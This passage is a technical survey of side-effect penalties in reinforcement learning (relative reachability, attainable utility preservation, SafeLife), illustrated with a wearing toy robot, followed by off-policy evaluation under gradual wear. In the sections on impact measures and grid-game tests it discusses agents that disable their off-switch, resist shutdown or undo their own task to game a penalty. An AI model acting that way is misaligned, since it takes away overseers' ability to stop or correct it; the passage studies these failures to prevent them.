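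More recent theory relaxes the smoothness assumption. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the assumption is hard to verify and can fail when other agents react abruptly, in which case no single stable policy may exist. A mixture of policies, from which the operator draws one at random for each episode, can still be "locally" stable in any environment, which is a weaker condition. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, so a mixture can be locally stable even if another policy would do better because of its advantages in rarely visited states. Global stability also accounts for those states, but alternatives are still evaluated in the environments that the deployed policies have produced.

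*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that aims for the optimal policy directly. It tries slightly different policies, measures how each performs in the environment it produces, and moves in the direction that improves performance. In the video example, a trial with one documentary in ten would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.516, so the algorithm would add documentaries, whereas ordinary retraining removes them. The guarantee requires a smooth response, frequent visits to every state and a penalty that outweighs the environment's response. It also assumes that the environment depends only on the current policy, so trials have no lasting effect. This assumption fails for the toy robot, where every trial of running would reduce the motors' remaining capacity by 1 percent.

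Convergence under retraining is not evidence that the environment is unharmed. Suppose a recommender shows gossip to 1,000 users, half of whom watch for 10 minutes a day and half for 3. If the second half leave, average daily viewing per user rises from 6.5 to 10 minutes, while total daily viewing falls from 6,500 to 5,000 minutes. Retraining will keep returning the same policy, because the users who would have preferred something else are no longer in the data.

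## Measures of side effects and how they handle wear

Penalties on torque, heat or battery cycles help only if somebody knows in advance what can wear out. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested the more general remedy of penalising change to the environment itself. The agent could still act, but it would prefer ways of doing its task that disturb little else. They reasoned that people's surroundings already suit them fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Side effects are also similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture.

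Most later proposals have the form

total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

where r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action, b is the baseline, and d is the distance between the two. The weight β determines how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid a change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the balance with a vase and an omelette. If breaking something costs 5, a robot that gains 1 by walking through a vase will go around it, while a robot that earns 50 for an omelette will still break the eggs.

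### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works if nothing else changes the environment, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test games, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Once the diner has eaten it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt, even though this doesn't help with its task.

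A second option is to compare the world with the state it would be in if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. This causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In another game, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for removing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

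Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives a penalty for each effect once, when it causes the effect, and gains nothing by undoing it later. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken whatever the agent did at that step. Turner and colleagues therefore use a model to predict the next several steps after acting and after doing nothing, with the agent idle during those steps in both cases, and compare the results.

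Projection doesn't solve the problem completely. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Projection penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer the never-acted baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To stop the agent from putting the other vase back on the belt, they would reward every state in which that vase is intact, instead of only the moment of rescue.

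Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no final state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal model of the task to distinguish effects the agent should preserve from those it may undo. The vase is intact because the agent completed its task, so the agent should leave it alone. The open door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent may close it. How to make this distinction for tasks without a distinct goal remains an open question.

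Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot carrying a heavy box, and Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a highway. If inaction would lead to a crash at every moment, almost anything else the car does looks harmless by comparison. One remedy is to replace inaction as the baseline with a policy that is safe but performs poorly, such as following the road slowly. Designers would have to find such a policy for each task, and Krakovna and colleagues in 2020 assume that someone supplies it. They add that the baseline doesn't need to be safe, because it is meant to filter out events that the agent did not cause. That reasoning holds for the sushi example, but if a car has already taken control from a human driver, it is responsible for what happens when it stops steering.

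### From distance to lost options

The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of baseline. Counting the features that differ is easy, but the result depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is constant under one description and always changing under another. Later measures are based instead on what the agent could still do.

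One measure of side effects is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It treats all irreversible changes alike, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In a game where a box blocks the way, the agent can push the box to the right, where it stays movable, or down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. Neither push can be fully undone, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the other side of the box. The penalty is therefore the same for both, and the agent takes the shorter route, which pushes the box into the corner.

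Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* averages the loss over all the states that the agent might want to reach:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If getting there takes N steps, R is γᴺ, where γ is at most 1. When γ is below 1, slower access counts as a partial loss. When γ is 1, the measure is undiscounted, and R depends only on whether the agent can reach x at all. Suppose ten states are reachable from the baseline, and eight of them are still reachable after the push to the right but only four after the push into the corner. The undiscounted penalties are then 0.2 and 0.6, so a large enough weight makes the agent push the box to the right.

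*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

and the agent receives the task reward minus

λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

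where λ is the weight. For example, let one auxiliary goal involve the vase and another involve reaching a window, and let each be worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Walking through the vase changes these values to 0 and 11, so the penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. Dividing by 20 gives 0.55. A detour that changes the values to 10 and 9 gives only 0.05. The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues expect that an action which ruins many arbitrary goals will usually ruin the intended one too.

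AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what the agent can attain, because a penalty on losses alone would leave the agent free to prevent its own shutdown. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch raises what it can attain on almost every goal.

The *future-task* method of 2020 gives a bonus for options that the agent has preserved. At the end of the current task, the bonus is

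β · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))

where F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps needed to complete it. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the next task is equally likely to be going to the door, two steps away, or putting flowers in the vase, which takes three. With β at 1, the bonus is (0.81 + 0.729)/2, or about 0.77. If the agent breaks the vase, the bonus falls to 0.405. But if a visitor would have broken the vase anyway, Nᵢ(b) is infinite for the flower task, which then adds nothing whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has no reason to get in the visitor's way. In environments without chance, Krakovna and colleagues show that this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the never-acted baseline.

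### Tests in small games

Turner and colleagues tested these designs in 2019 on five grid games, each with one possible side effect. They gave the agent 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, though five were enough in the game with a crate. Each entry below shows whether the agent behaved as intended:

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Doesn't put vase back | Lets a pallet pass |
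|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, one-step baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table mainly compares baselines and the treatment of gains. Relative reachability used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses, but Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five games with AUP's design choices. Krakovna and colleagues' own experiments also suggest this, since both measures performed well with the one-step baseline in the sushi, vase and box games.

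Those experiments also gave each penalty a considerable advantage, because the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who doesn't know which side effect to expect can't choose a weight that way.

The 2020 experiments chose the weight more realistically, using the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. In one game, a variant of Sokoban, the agent collects coins and can reach them sooner by wedging boxes against walls. With two boxes, agents wedged both without a bonus and neither with the exact future-task bonus. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but a neural network approximation reduced the average number of wedged boxes from 3 to 1.04. In the sushi game, adding the baseline reduced interference by the agent using the network from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

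### SafeLife

These games have at most a few dozen states or a handful of objects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead uses SafeLife, a set of games with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells form fragile patterns that have no effect on the reward, and the agent can destroy them just by coming close.

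The side-effect score compares the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points.

Computing thousands of auxiliary values was out of the question, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal that they had not designed for the task. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how to maximise it and the remaining 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty. In the table, 100 percent is the result of the same training algorithm without a penalty:

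| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

With a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward. Nothing moves by itself in those tasks, so the count of changed cells is close to the side-effect score. In the last task, where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

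The results are encouraging, but the evaluation was lenient because agents played the same eight levels they had trained on. In another experiment on the easiest task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP still caused fewer than training without a penalty. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and they could not explain why.

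SafeLife also provides little information about wear, because the agent never becomes slower or weaker and each episode begins with an undamaged level. Such a test would not distinguish a policy that did a little harm every day from one that did the same harm only once.

### The toy robot under each measure

Relative reachability can miss the toy robot's wear entirely. Suppose the robot's state records only where it and its parcels are. A robot that has run for 23 days is slower, but it can still get everywhere, so undiscounted reachability gives a penalty of zero. The penalty is still zero after 100 days and becomes positive only when a part fails and some place is out of reach.

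Adding wear to the state changes the result. If the state also includes the number of past runs, from 0 to 100, each run makes one of these 101 levels permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 1/101, or about 0.01. A weight of 300 raises the penalty to about 3 per run, enough to make the robot walk throughout. But the penalty would be the same if each run destroyed a millionth of the motors' capacity instead of 1 percent, because the measure counts levels of wear and the designer decides how many there are.

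With discounting, reachability falls as the robot slows, without this bookkeeping. A delivery point 10 steps away for a new robot is 12.6 steps away after 23 runs. With γ at 0.99, its reachability falls from 0.904 to 0.881. A single run lowers it by only 0.0009.

The future-task bonus also depends on travel time, so it falls as the robot wears. However, the rule for choosing the bonus's weight keeps it from preventing this wear. The exact version uses the highest weight at which the agent still earns full reward on its current task. The toy robot can earn its full reward of 10 only by running, so this weight lets it run. The approximate version requires only 90 percent of full reward, but walking earns 80 percent, so the robot still runs.

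AUP does much better if one of the auxiliary goals depends on the motors, such as earning as much as possible by walking on every day after today. On the first of 100 days, a robot that stays idle can still earn 99 × 8 = 792 under this goal, while one that runs can earn 784.08. The unscaled penalty for running is therefore 7.92, close to the 8.1 by which the first run actually reduces later earnings. With a weight of 1, a robot that considers only each day's reward minus this penalty walks for 75 days and then runs for 25. It earns 822.2, compared with 822.4 under the best possible schedule.

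This success depends on how far ahead the auxiliary goal looks, what the goal is, and how the robot learns its auxiliary values. If the goal looks only one day ahead, the first penalty is 0.08, and the robot runs every day. If the goal is to speak to visitors, the motors don't matter and the penalty is zero. The robot also has to know that running causes wear. If it learns its auxiliary values in a simulator with perfect motors, or in one-day episodes, it will calculate no loss.

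The scaling in the AUP formula causes a separate problem. Dividing 7.92 by 792 gives 0.01, and the result is the same on every other day because the loss and the total shrink in proportion. The penalty for a run therefore no longer falls as the robot nears the end of its life, but deterring a new robot from running now requires λ to be above 200. At that weight, any action that changes attainable utility by 4 percent incurs a penalty of 8, equal to the reward for a day of walking. Standing still may then be the robot's best option. Wear is a small fractional loss that matters because it lasts, and a measure based on fractions gives it little weight compared with large but brief changes.

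A drawback of penalising gains is that AUP with the one-step baseline discourages repairs. After 23 runs, new motors would raise the robot's walking reward from 6.35 to 8. This change of 1.65, relative to doing nothing that day, is about 20 times the one-day penalty for the first run. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for the repair, but also the penalty for disabling an off-switch. Under the never-acted baseline, the repair reduces the penalty because it returns the motors to the condition of a robot that has stayed idle. Like closing the front door, this is a desirable form of undoing.

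Even a baseline in which the robot never acted discourages some maintenance. If motors corrode while the robot stands idle, regular oiling keeps them in better condition than in the baseline, and a measure that penalizes all change penalizes that improvement. Designers can avoid this by using a reference policy that walks and oils the motors on schedule, so that oiling incurs no penalty and neglecting it counts as damage.

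A threshold can also miss small losses that add up. Suppose the designer ignores changes below 2 percent to filter out noise. Each run reduces the motors' capacity by 1 percent relative to a day of inaction, so no run incurs a penalty under the one-step baseline. After 100 runs, the motors have lost 63 percent of their capacity. The never-acted baseline compares the robot with one that has no wear, so the measured loss exceeds 2 percent on the third run.

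That baseline also penalizes old wear again every day. With tomorrow's walking reward as the auxiliary value, a run on the first day adds a penalty of 0.08 a day for as long as the wear lasts. Over 100 days the penalties total 8, again close to the true loss. But if the learner's objective covers only today's return, it includes only the first 0.08.

Codebases pose the opposite problem from motors. Version control lets an agent restore almost any earlier state of the code, so undiscounted reachability assigns almost no penalty to tangled code. The ability to complete later changes would be a useful auxiliary goal. Pan and colleagues measured this ability by giving agents the same tasks on two versions of a repository.

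### Which changes matter, and how much

Most measures of impact do not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces 10 tonnes of toxic waste and another produces 20 tonnes of oxygen, the system chooses the toxic one. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the system still chooses the smaller mass whenever the penalty is low enough to allow production. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so cost nothing.

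One reply, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, is to give important states or goals more weight. Turner and colleagues suggested using goals from earlier jobs. A factory robot that had learned to handle vases, clean floors and operate equipment would then avoid harming any of these. Lindner and colleagues object that designers would again have to specify what they value, which general penalties were meant to avoid. This is true, but designers would have less to specify. The owner of the toy robot would need to name one job that uses the motors, without knowing how running wears them or how much.

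In a chaotic environment, almost any action can change a great deal. A robot moving about may slightly alter the weather weeks later, and a powerful model would predict the difference. A heavy penalty on such changes then stops the agent from acting, and a light one fails to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories, so that random disturbances largely cancel out. Another partial answer is to measure lost options, as AUP does. When cells appeared at random in SafeLife, AUP reduced side effects by 61 percent and increased the reward, while the penalty on changed cells left the agent almost useless.

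Projections that assume an idle agent can also mislead. An agent that jumps and then does nothing will land badly, so the projection overstates the danger of jumping. Lindner and colleagues would instead continue the projection with the agent's actual policy. This matters for wear because the projection would then show the effects of continuing the present habit. The toy robot's projection would include many more runs instead of one run followed by rest.

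The penalty weight, λ, is hard to choose. In the small games of 2019, a λ above 1 always stopped the agent from reaching its goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In SafeLife, a final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values stopped it from moving.

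Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but scores from weaker AI models or other evaluators take the place of the auxiliary values. After each action, the weight changes by

λ_new = λ_old + η · (ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of violations that the user accepts, and η is a step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. The weight therefore holds steady at one violation in every 20 actions. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the rates of violation closely matched the targets.

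If someone can recognise a violation soon after it happens, this answers Lindner and colleagues' point about the weight. But gradual wear can't be recognised that soon. If every run of the toy robot looks safe on the day, ℓ is always 0, and the weight falls every day while the motors wear out.

### Asking people and changing the surroundings

A system can also learn from people which effects they mind, instead of deriving a penalty from a general measure. Saisubramanian and colleagues used simulated feedback to test this on their robot that pushes a box over a rug and their car that splashes pedestrians. Severe side effects carried a penalty of 10 and mild ones a penalty of 5. The agent collected feedback, trained a model to predict the penalty in situations it had not asked about, and replanned without giving up more task reward than the user allowed.

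The form of the feedback affected what the agent learned. When people corrected the agent's actions as it worked, it needed relatively few examples, but somebody had to watch it constantly. Asking for approval of randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 questions. When the reviewer objected only to severe effects, the agent did not learn about mild ones. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contained no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

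None of these methods reliably prevented side effects when the agent could not observe what caused them. A robot whose state did not include the type of floor could not learn to avoid rugs, however often people objected. Wear raises the same problem, and its delayed effects also put it outside this method. A mechanic could deal with both problems by measuring the motors every evening. The measurements would give the robot its level of wear and link each day's loss to that day's action. The owner would still have to decide how much each lost percent matters.

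Saisubramanian and colleagues' other approach leaves the agent as it is and changes its surroundings. A person watches some sample runs, estimates the harm, and looks for the modification with the highest value:

value = harm before − harm after − cost of the modification

In the driving example, going fast through a deep pothole may damage the car and costs 5, while going fast through a shallow one costs 2. Filling a pothole costs 2, and lowering the speed limit costs 0.5 per pothole. Filling a deep pothole on the car's route therefore saves 5 − 2 = 3. Lowering the limit saves 4.5 but slows the car. Filling a shallow pothole breaks even.

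In the simulated room, five sample runs were enough to find a change, such as laying a protective sheet over the rug, that removed the side effects without affecting the robot's route. The person could choose from 24 modifications, and considering only three varied ones worked about as well as considering them all. On the road, ten sample runs were enough if the person could evaluate every modification. When the person could evaluate only four, some harm remained. The car's task performance also had to be allowed to drop by up to 25 percent, because avoiding the potholes meant slowing down or taking a longer route.

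Unlike the feedback method, this approach can address harm that arises from a whole sequence of actions, so it suits wear. It also works when nobody can retrain the policy. Suppose a smoother floor halves the toy robot's wear to 0.5 percent per run. A robot that always runs would then earn about 788 in 100 days instead of 634, so the floor is worth up to 154 units of reward. A speed limiter that forces the robot to walk would raise the total to 800, a gain of 166. To choose between them, the owner needs to know how much of the wear comes from running and what the robot would earn under a policy it may never have tried.

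## Estimating an untried policy from logged data

The toy robot's owner could run another policy to find out how much reward it earns, but if the policy is harmful, running it would cause the harm. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by estimating the performance of one policy, the target policy, from data that a different one, the logging policy, has already collected. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used it in online advertising, where a company wants evidence that a new policy will perform well before any customer encounters it. The same kind of evidence could keep a harmful policy off a machine, provided that the estimate includes the damage, which it usually doesn't when the damage is gradual wear.

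### Reweighting the log

Suppose the robot has followed a logging policy that runs on a random 20 percent of days, and the owner is considering a target policy that runs on 80 percent. Running would be four times as common under the target policy and walking a quarter as common, so each logged run should count four times and each logged walk a quarter of a time. These factors are importance weights:

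ρ = π(a) / β(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a under the target policy and β(a) is its probability under the logging policy. On a new robot, leaving wear aside, a run contributes 4 × 10 = 40 and a walk contributes 0.25 × 8 = 2. The average contribution is

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6

which is exactly what the target policy would earn, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8. The two always agree on average because β cancels:

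Σ β(a) · (π(a) / β(a)) · r(a) = Σ π(a) · r(a)

Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, adapted it to episodes with many steps. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The environment's part is the same for both policies, so it cancels as well, and the weight of an episode is

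ρ = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The estimate is the average of ρ · G over the logged episodes, G being the return. The calculation requires no model of the environment, only the logged observations, actions and rewards and the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions. As Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, point out, it also works when the policy observes only part of the state, which matters for hidden wear.

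The method requires support, meaning that the logging policy must give some probability to every action the target policy might take. If the robot had always walked, the log would contain no runs to count four times. Each walk would have a weight of 0.2, and the estimate would be 1.6 instead of 9.6. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that operators of systems such as recommenders often add a little random exploration so that the log covers the alternatives. For the toy robot, the 20 runs in 100 days that provide the necessary data also reduce the motors' capacity by 18 percent.

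### Noise in short and long episodes

Importance sampling is right on average, but a single log can be far off. A robot that runs with a probability of 20 percent won't run on exactly 20 days out of 100. If it happens to run on 25, the estimate is 11.5, more than any policy can earn. If it runs on 15, the estimate is 7.7. Weighted importance sampling reduces this noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

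estimate = Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

The two logs then give 9.68 and 9.48. The weighting also biases the estimate, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. With only one logged day, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that day's return, which averages 8.4, the logging policy's performance. Precup and colleagues compared the methods in 100 randomly generated environments, with one test using the same 20 and 80 percent split as here, and found that the weighted version did much better than the ordinary one.

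They also proposed a per-decision version. A reward cannot depend on actions taken after it, so multiplying it by the weights of those actions usually adds only noise. Each reward is therefore multiplied by the weights up to its own step:

estimate = Σₜ (ρ₁ · … · ρₜ) · Rₜ

Leaving out the later weights doesn't change the average, because each of them averages 1 whatever happened before. If the toy robot had two jobs a day and chose separately for each, the target policy would earn 19.2 a day, and leaving out the later weights would reduce the standard deviation of an estimate from one day from 62 to 40. However, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed that the per-decision version does not always reduce the variance. For example, if every episode brings a reward of 1 and then a reward of −1,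 the return and the ordinary estimate are always zero, but the per-decision estimate is ρ₁ − ρ₁ρ₂, which varies between episodes.

None of these versions copes well with long episodes. With ten jobs a day, a day of ten runs has a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The target policy would produce such a day about once in nine days, but the log would contain one in about ten million. A typical logged day, with two runs and eight walks, has a weight of 1/4,096. Most logs therefore give an estimate close to zero, and a rare one gives an enormous estimate. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave the problem its name. Jiang and Xie show that the error is at most proportional to

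√(Cᵀ / n)

where C is the largest weight of a single step, T is the number of steps and n is the number of episodes. The weighted version has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues proved that it can need on the order of 2ᵀ episodes to reduce the squared error by a constant factor.

Anyone deciding whether to deploy a policy needs to know how wrong the estimate of its performance could be. Thomas and colleagues therefore calculate a lower limit that the policy's performance exceeds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 percent. They tested this on a 20-step driving task with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A single weighted return could have reached about 2.5 billion, although the largest in 100,000 episodes was 316 and the average was 0.191. A standard formula based on the possible range gave a lower limit of −5.8 million. Their formula first reduces every value above a threshold,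 here about 100, to that threshold. This cannot raise the average, so the lower limit remains valid, and it came out at 0.154. An owner who requires at least 0.15 could approve this policy without a trial, but would reject a policy whose limit was lower, even if that policy was good and there was too little data to show it.

Other methods rely less on weights. Fitted Q evaluation trains a function to predict the total future reward from each state and action, by repeatedly fitting it to the observed reward plus its own prediction for the next state. According to *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this can produce a large bias when the log covers the relevant states and actions poorly. Doubly robust methods start from such a prediction, q, and use the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision, the estimate is

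Σ π(a) · q(a) + ρ · (r − q(logged action))

Suppose a model predicts 9.5 for running and 8.2 for walking, so its estimate for the target policy is 9.24. With the correction, a logged run gives 11.24 and a logged walk gives 9.19. These estimates still average 9.6, but they are much closer together than the 40 and 2 from plain importance sampling.

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently the most accurate. A hybrid of fitted Q evaluation and importance weights was within 10 percent of the best method in 30.0 percent of conditions, fitted Q evaluation alone in 23.7 percent, and the best pure importance-sampling method in 4.7 percent. Every kind of method was less accurate when episodes were long or when the policy being evaluated differed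 greatly from the one that produced the data.

### The robot's log with wear

The calculation for the new robot left out wear. With a loss of 1 percent per run, the logging policy reduces the motors' capacity by an average of 0.2 percent a day, to about 82 percent after 100 days. Each day's importance-sampling estimate is still correct on average for the robot's condition that day, in which the target policy would have earned 9.6 times the remaining capacity. These estimates average about 8.7 over the 100 logged days.

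8.7 is too high a forecast for the next 100 days, because the robot is already more worn on day 101 than it was on average in the log. An analyst who noticed the decline and extended it would get a forecast that starts at 7.86 on day 101, falls by 0.2 percent a day and averages about 7.1. This is still too high, because the target policy runs four times as often and would wear the motors by 0.8 percent a day. It would earn about 5.4 on average.

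| Average daily return over the next 100 days | Keep the logging policy | Switch to the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the average of the log | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Forecast from extending the decline | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Actual | 6.2 | 5.4 |

Both forecasts wrongly favour switching. Extending the decline works for the logging policy because the log shows the wear that policy causes. For the target policy, the forecast is right only on the first day, when the robot's condition depends entirely on the past. By day 200, the forecast is 6.4 and the actual return is 3.5.

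More data would not correct this. The figures above are averages over many possible logs. A straight line fitted to one robot's daily estimates gives a forecast with a standard error of about 5. A fleet of robots with the same logging policy would reduce the standard error almost to zero, but the forecast would settle near 7 instead of 5.4. A confidence limit has the same problem, because with enough robots the lower limit on the log's average approaches 8.7, and the owner would confidently approve the harmful policy.

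Treating each day as a separate episode causes the bias. If all 100 days count as one episode, the weights cover every earlier choice between running and walking, so they also account for the wear those choices caused. Importance sampling then gives an unbiased estimate of what a new robot would earn in its first 100 days under the target policy, which is about 6.6 a day. But this estimate is very noisy. The number of robots needed to average out the noise grows roughly with the average squared weight, which is 3.25 for one day and 3.25¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹, for 100 days.

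Guo and colleagues describe a case in which cutting is safe. If the state at some point has the same distribution under both policies, an analyst can weight the parts before and after that point separately. In their simulated taxi task, the moment after the taxi picks up its passenger is such a point, because the passenger is equally likely to have been at any of four places. The end of the toy robot's day is not such a point, because wear carries over to the next day. But if a mechanic installed new motors every five days, an analyst could cut the log at each replacement, and the average squared weight would be about 363.

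Committing to each choice for longer also helps. If the robot chose between running and walking only once every ten days, it would make ten decisions in 100 days, and the average squared weight would fall from 10⁵¹ to about 131,000. In the taxi simulation, committing to several steps at a time reduced the squared error by about a factor of ten. The owner would still need a very large fleet, and the method can evaluate only policies that make such commitments.

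*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* replaces the long product of weights with the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. This works if the log covers the states that the target policy would reach. After 100 logged days, the robot's motors have about 82 percent of their capacity, and another 100 days under the target policy would reduce that to 37 percent. The log contains almost no data on a robot in that condition, too little to estimate the ratio. A model that includes wear would also have to extrapolate.

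### Forecasts that treat change as coming from outside

Some methods do account for changes in the environment between episodes. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) observed in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* that the average of past estimates lags behind any steady trend. They instead calculated a separate estimate for each past episode and treated these estimates as a time series, like monthly sales. They then predicted the next value with an ARIMA model, a standard forecasting tool that uses recent values and recent forecast errors.

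They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and accelerates less well with every episode, as if its tyres were wearing out. The target policy's return fell from about −400 to about −650. The forecasts had a typical error of 17.2, compared with 68.2 for the plain average. On marketing data from three large companies, the method halved the error where the trend was strong, reduced it by about 14 percent where the trend was mild, and made no difference where there was hardly any trend.

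The method assumes that the pattern in past estimates will continue. Thomas and colleagues recognise that a driver who brakes more may wear out the brake pads faster, and their definition of a changing environment allows for this. But their forecast uses only the series of estimates, and their simulated car loses acceleration at the same rate however it drives. Their tests would also have missed any forecasting error caused by such wear, because they covered only the next point in the log. For the toy robot, the forecast for day 101 is 7.86, which is correct, and the error appears only after the target policy has been running for a while.

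*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, by Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), uses a similar forecast to choose policies. Their algorithm, Prognosticator, makes a per-decision estimate of a candidate policy's performance in each past episode, fits a curve to the estimates and extends it. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the forecast instead of the past average. With a straight line and three past episodes, the forecast for the fourth is

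−(2/3) · J₁ + (1/3) · J₂ + (4/3) · J₃

Because the oldest estimate has a negative weight, the algorithm favors policies whose estimates are rising. If one policy's estimates, from oldest to newest, are 10, 9 and 8 and another's are 5, 6 and 7, the forecasts are 7 and 8, so the algorithm ranks the second policy higher even though its estimate was lower every time. In practice, the algorithm fitted smooth waves instead of straight lines, to allow for other trends.

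Prognosticator was tested on a simulated diabetes patient whose body changes over time, a recommender whose users' interests follow seasonal cycles, and a task with a moving goal. The comparison methods either updated the policy using only the latest data or gave all past data equal weight. As the environment changed faster, the performance of both dropped quickly, while Prognosticator's dropped less. For the diabetes patient, where doses vary continuously and importance weights are very noisy, only the version with weighted importance sampling did clearly better than the comparison methods. The reported results use the best of 2,000 settings tried for each algorithm, a search that an operator with one real patient could not run.

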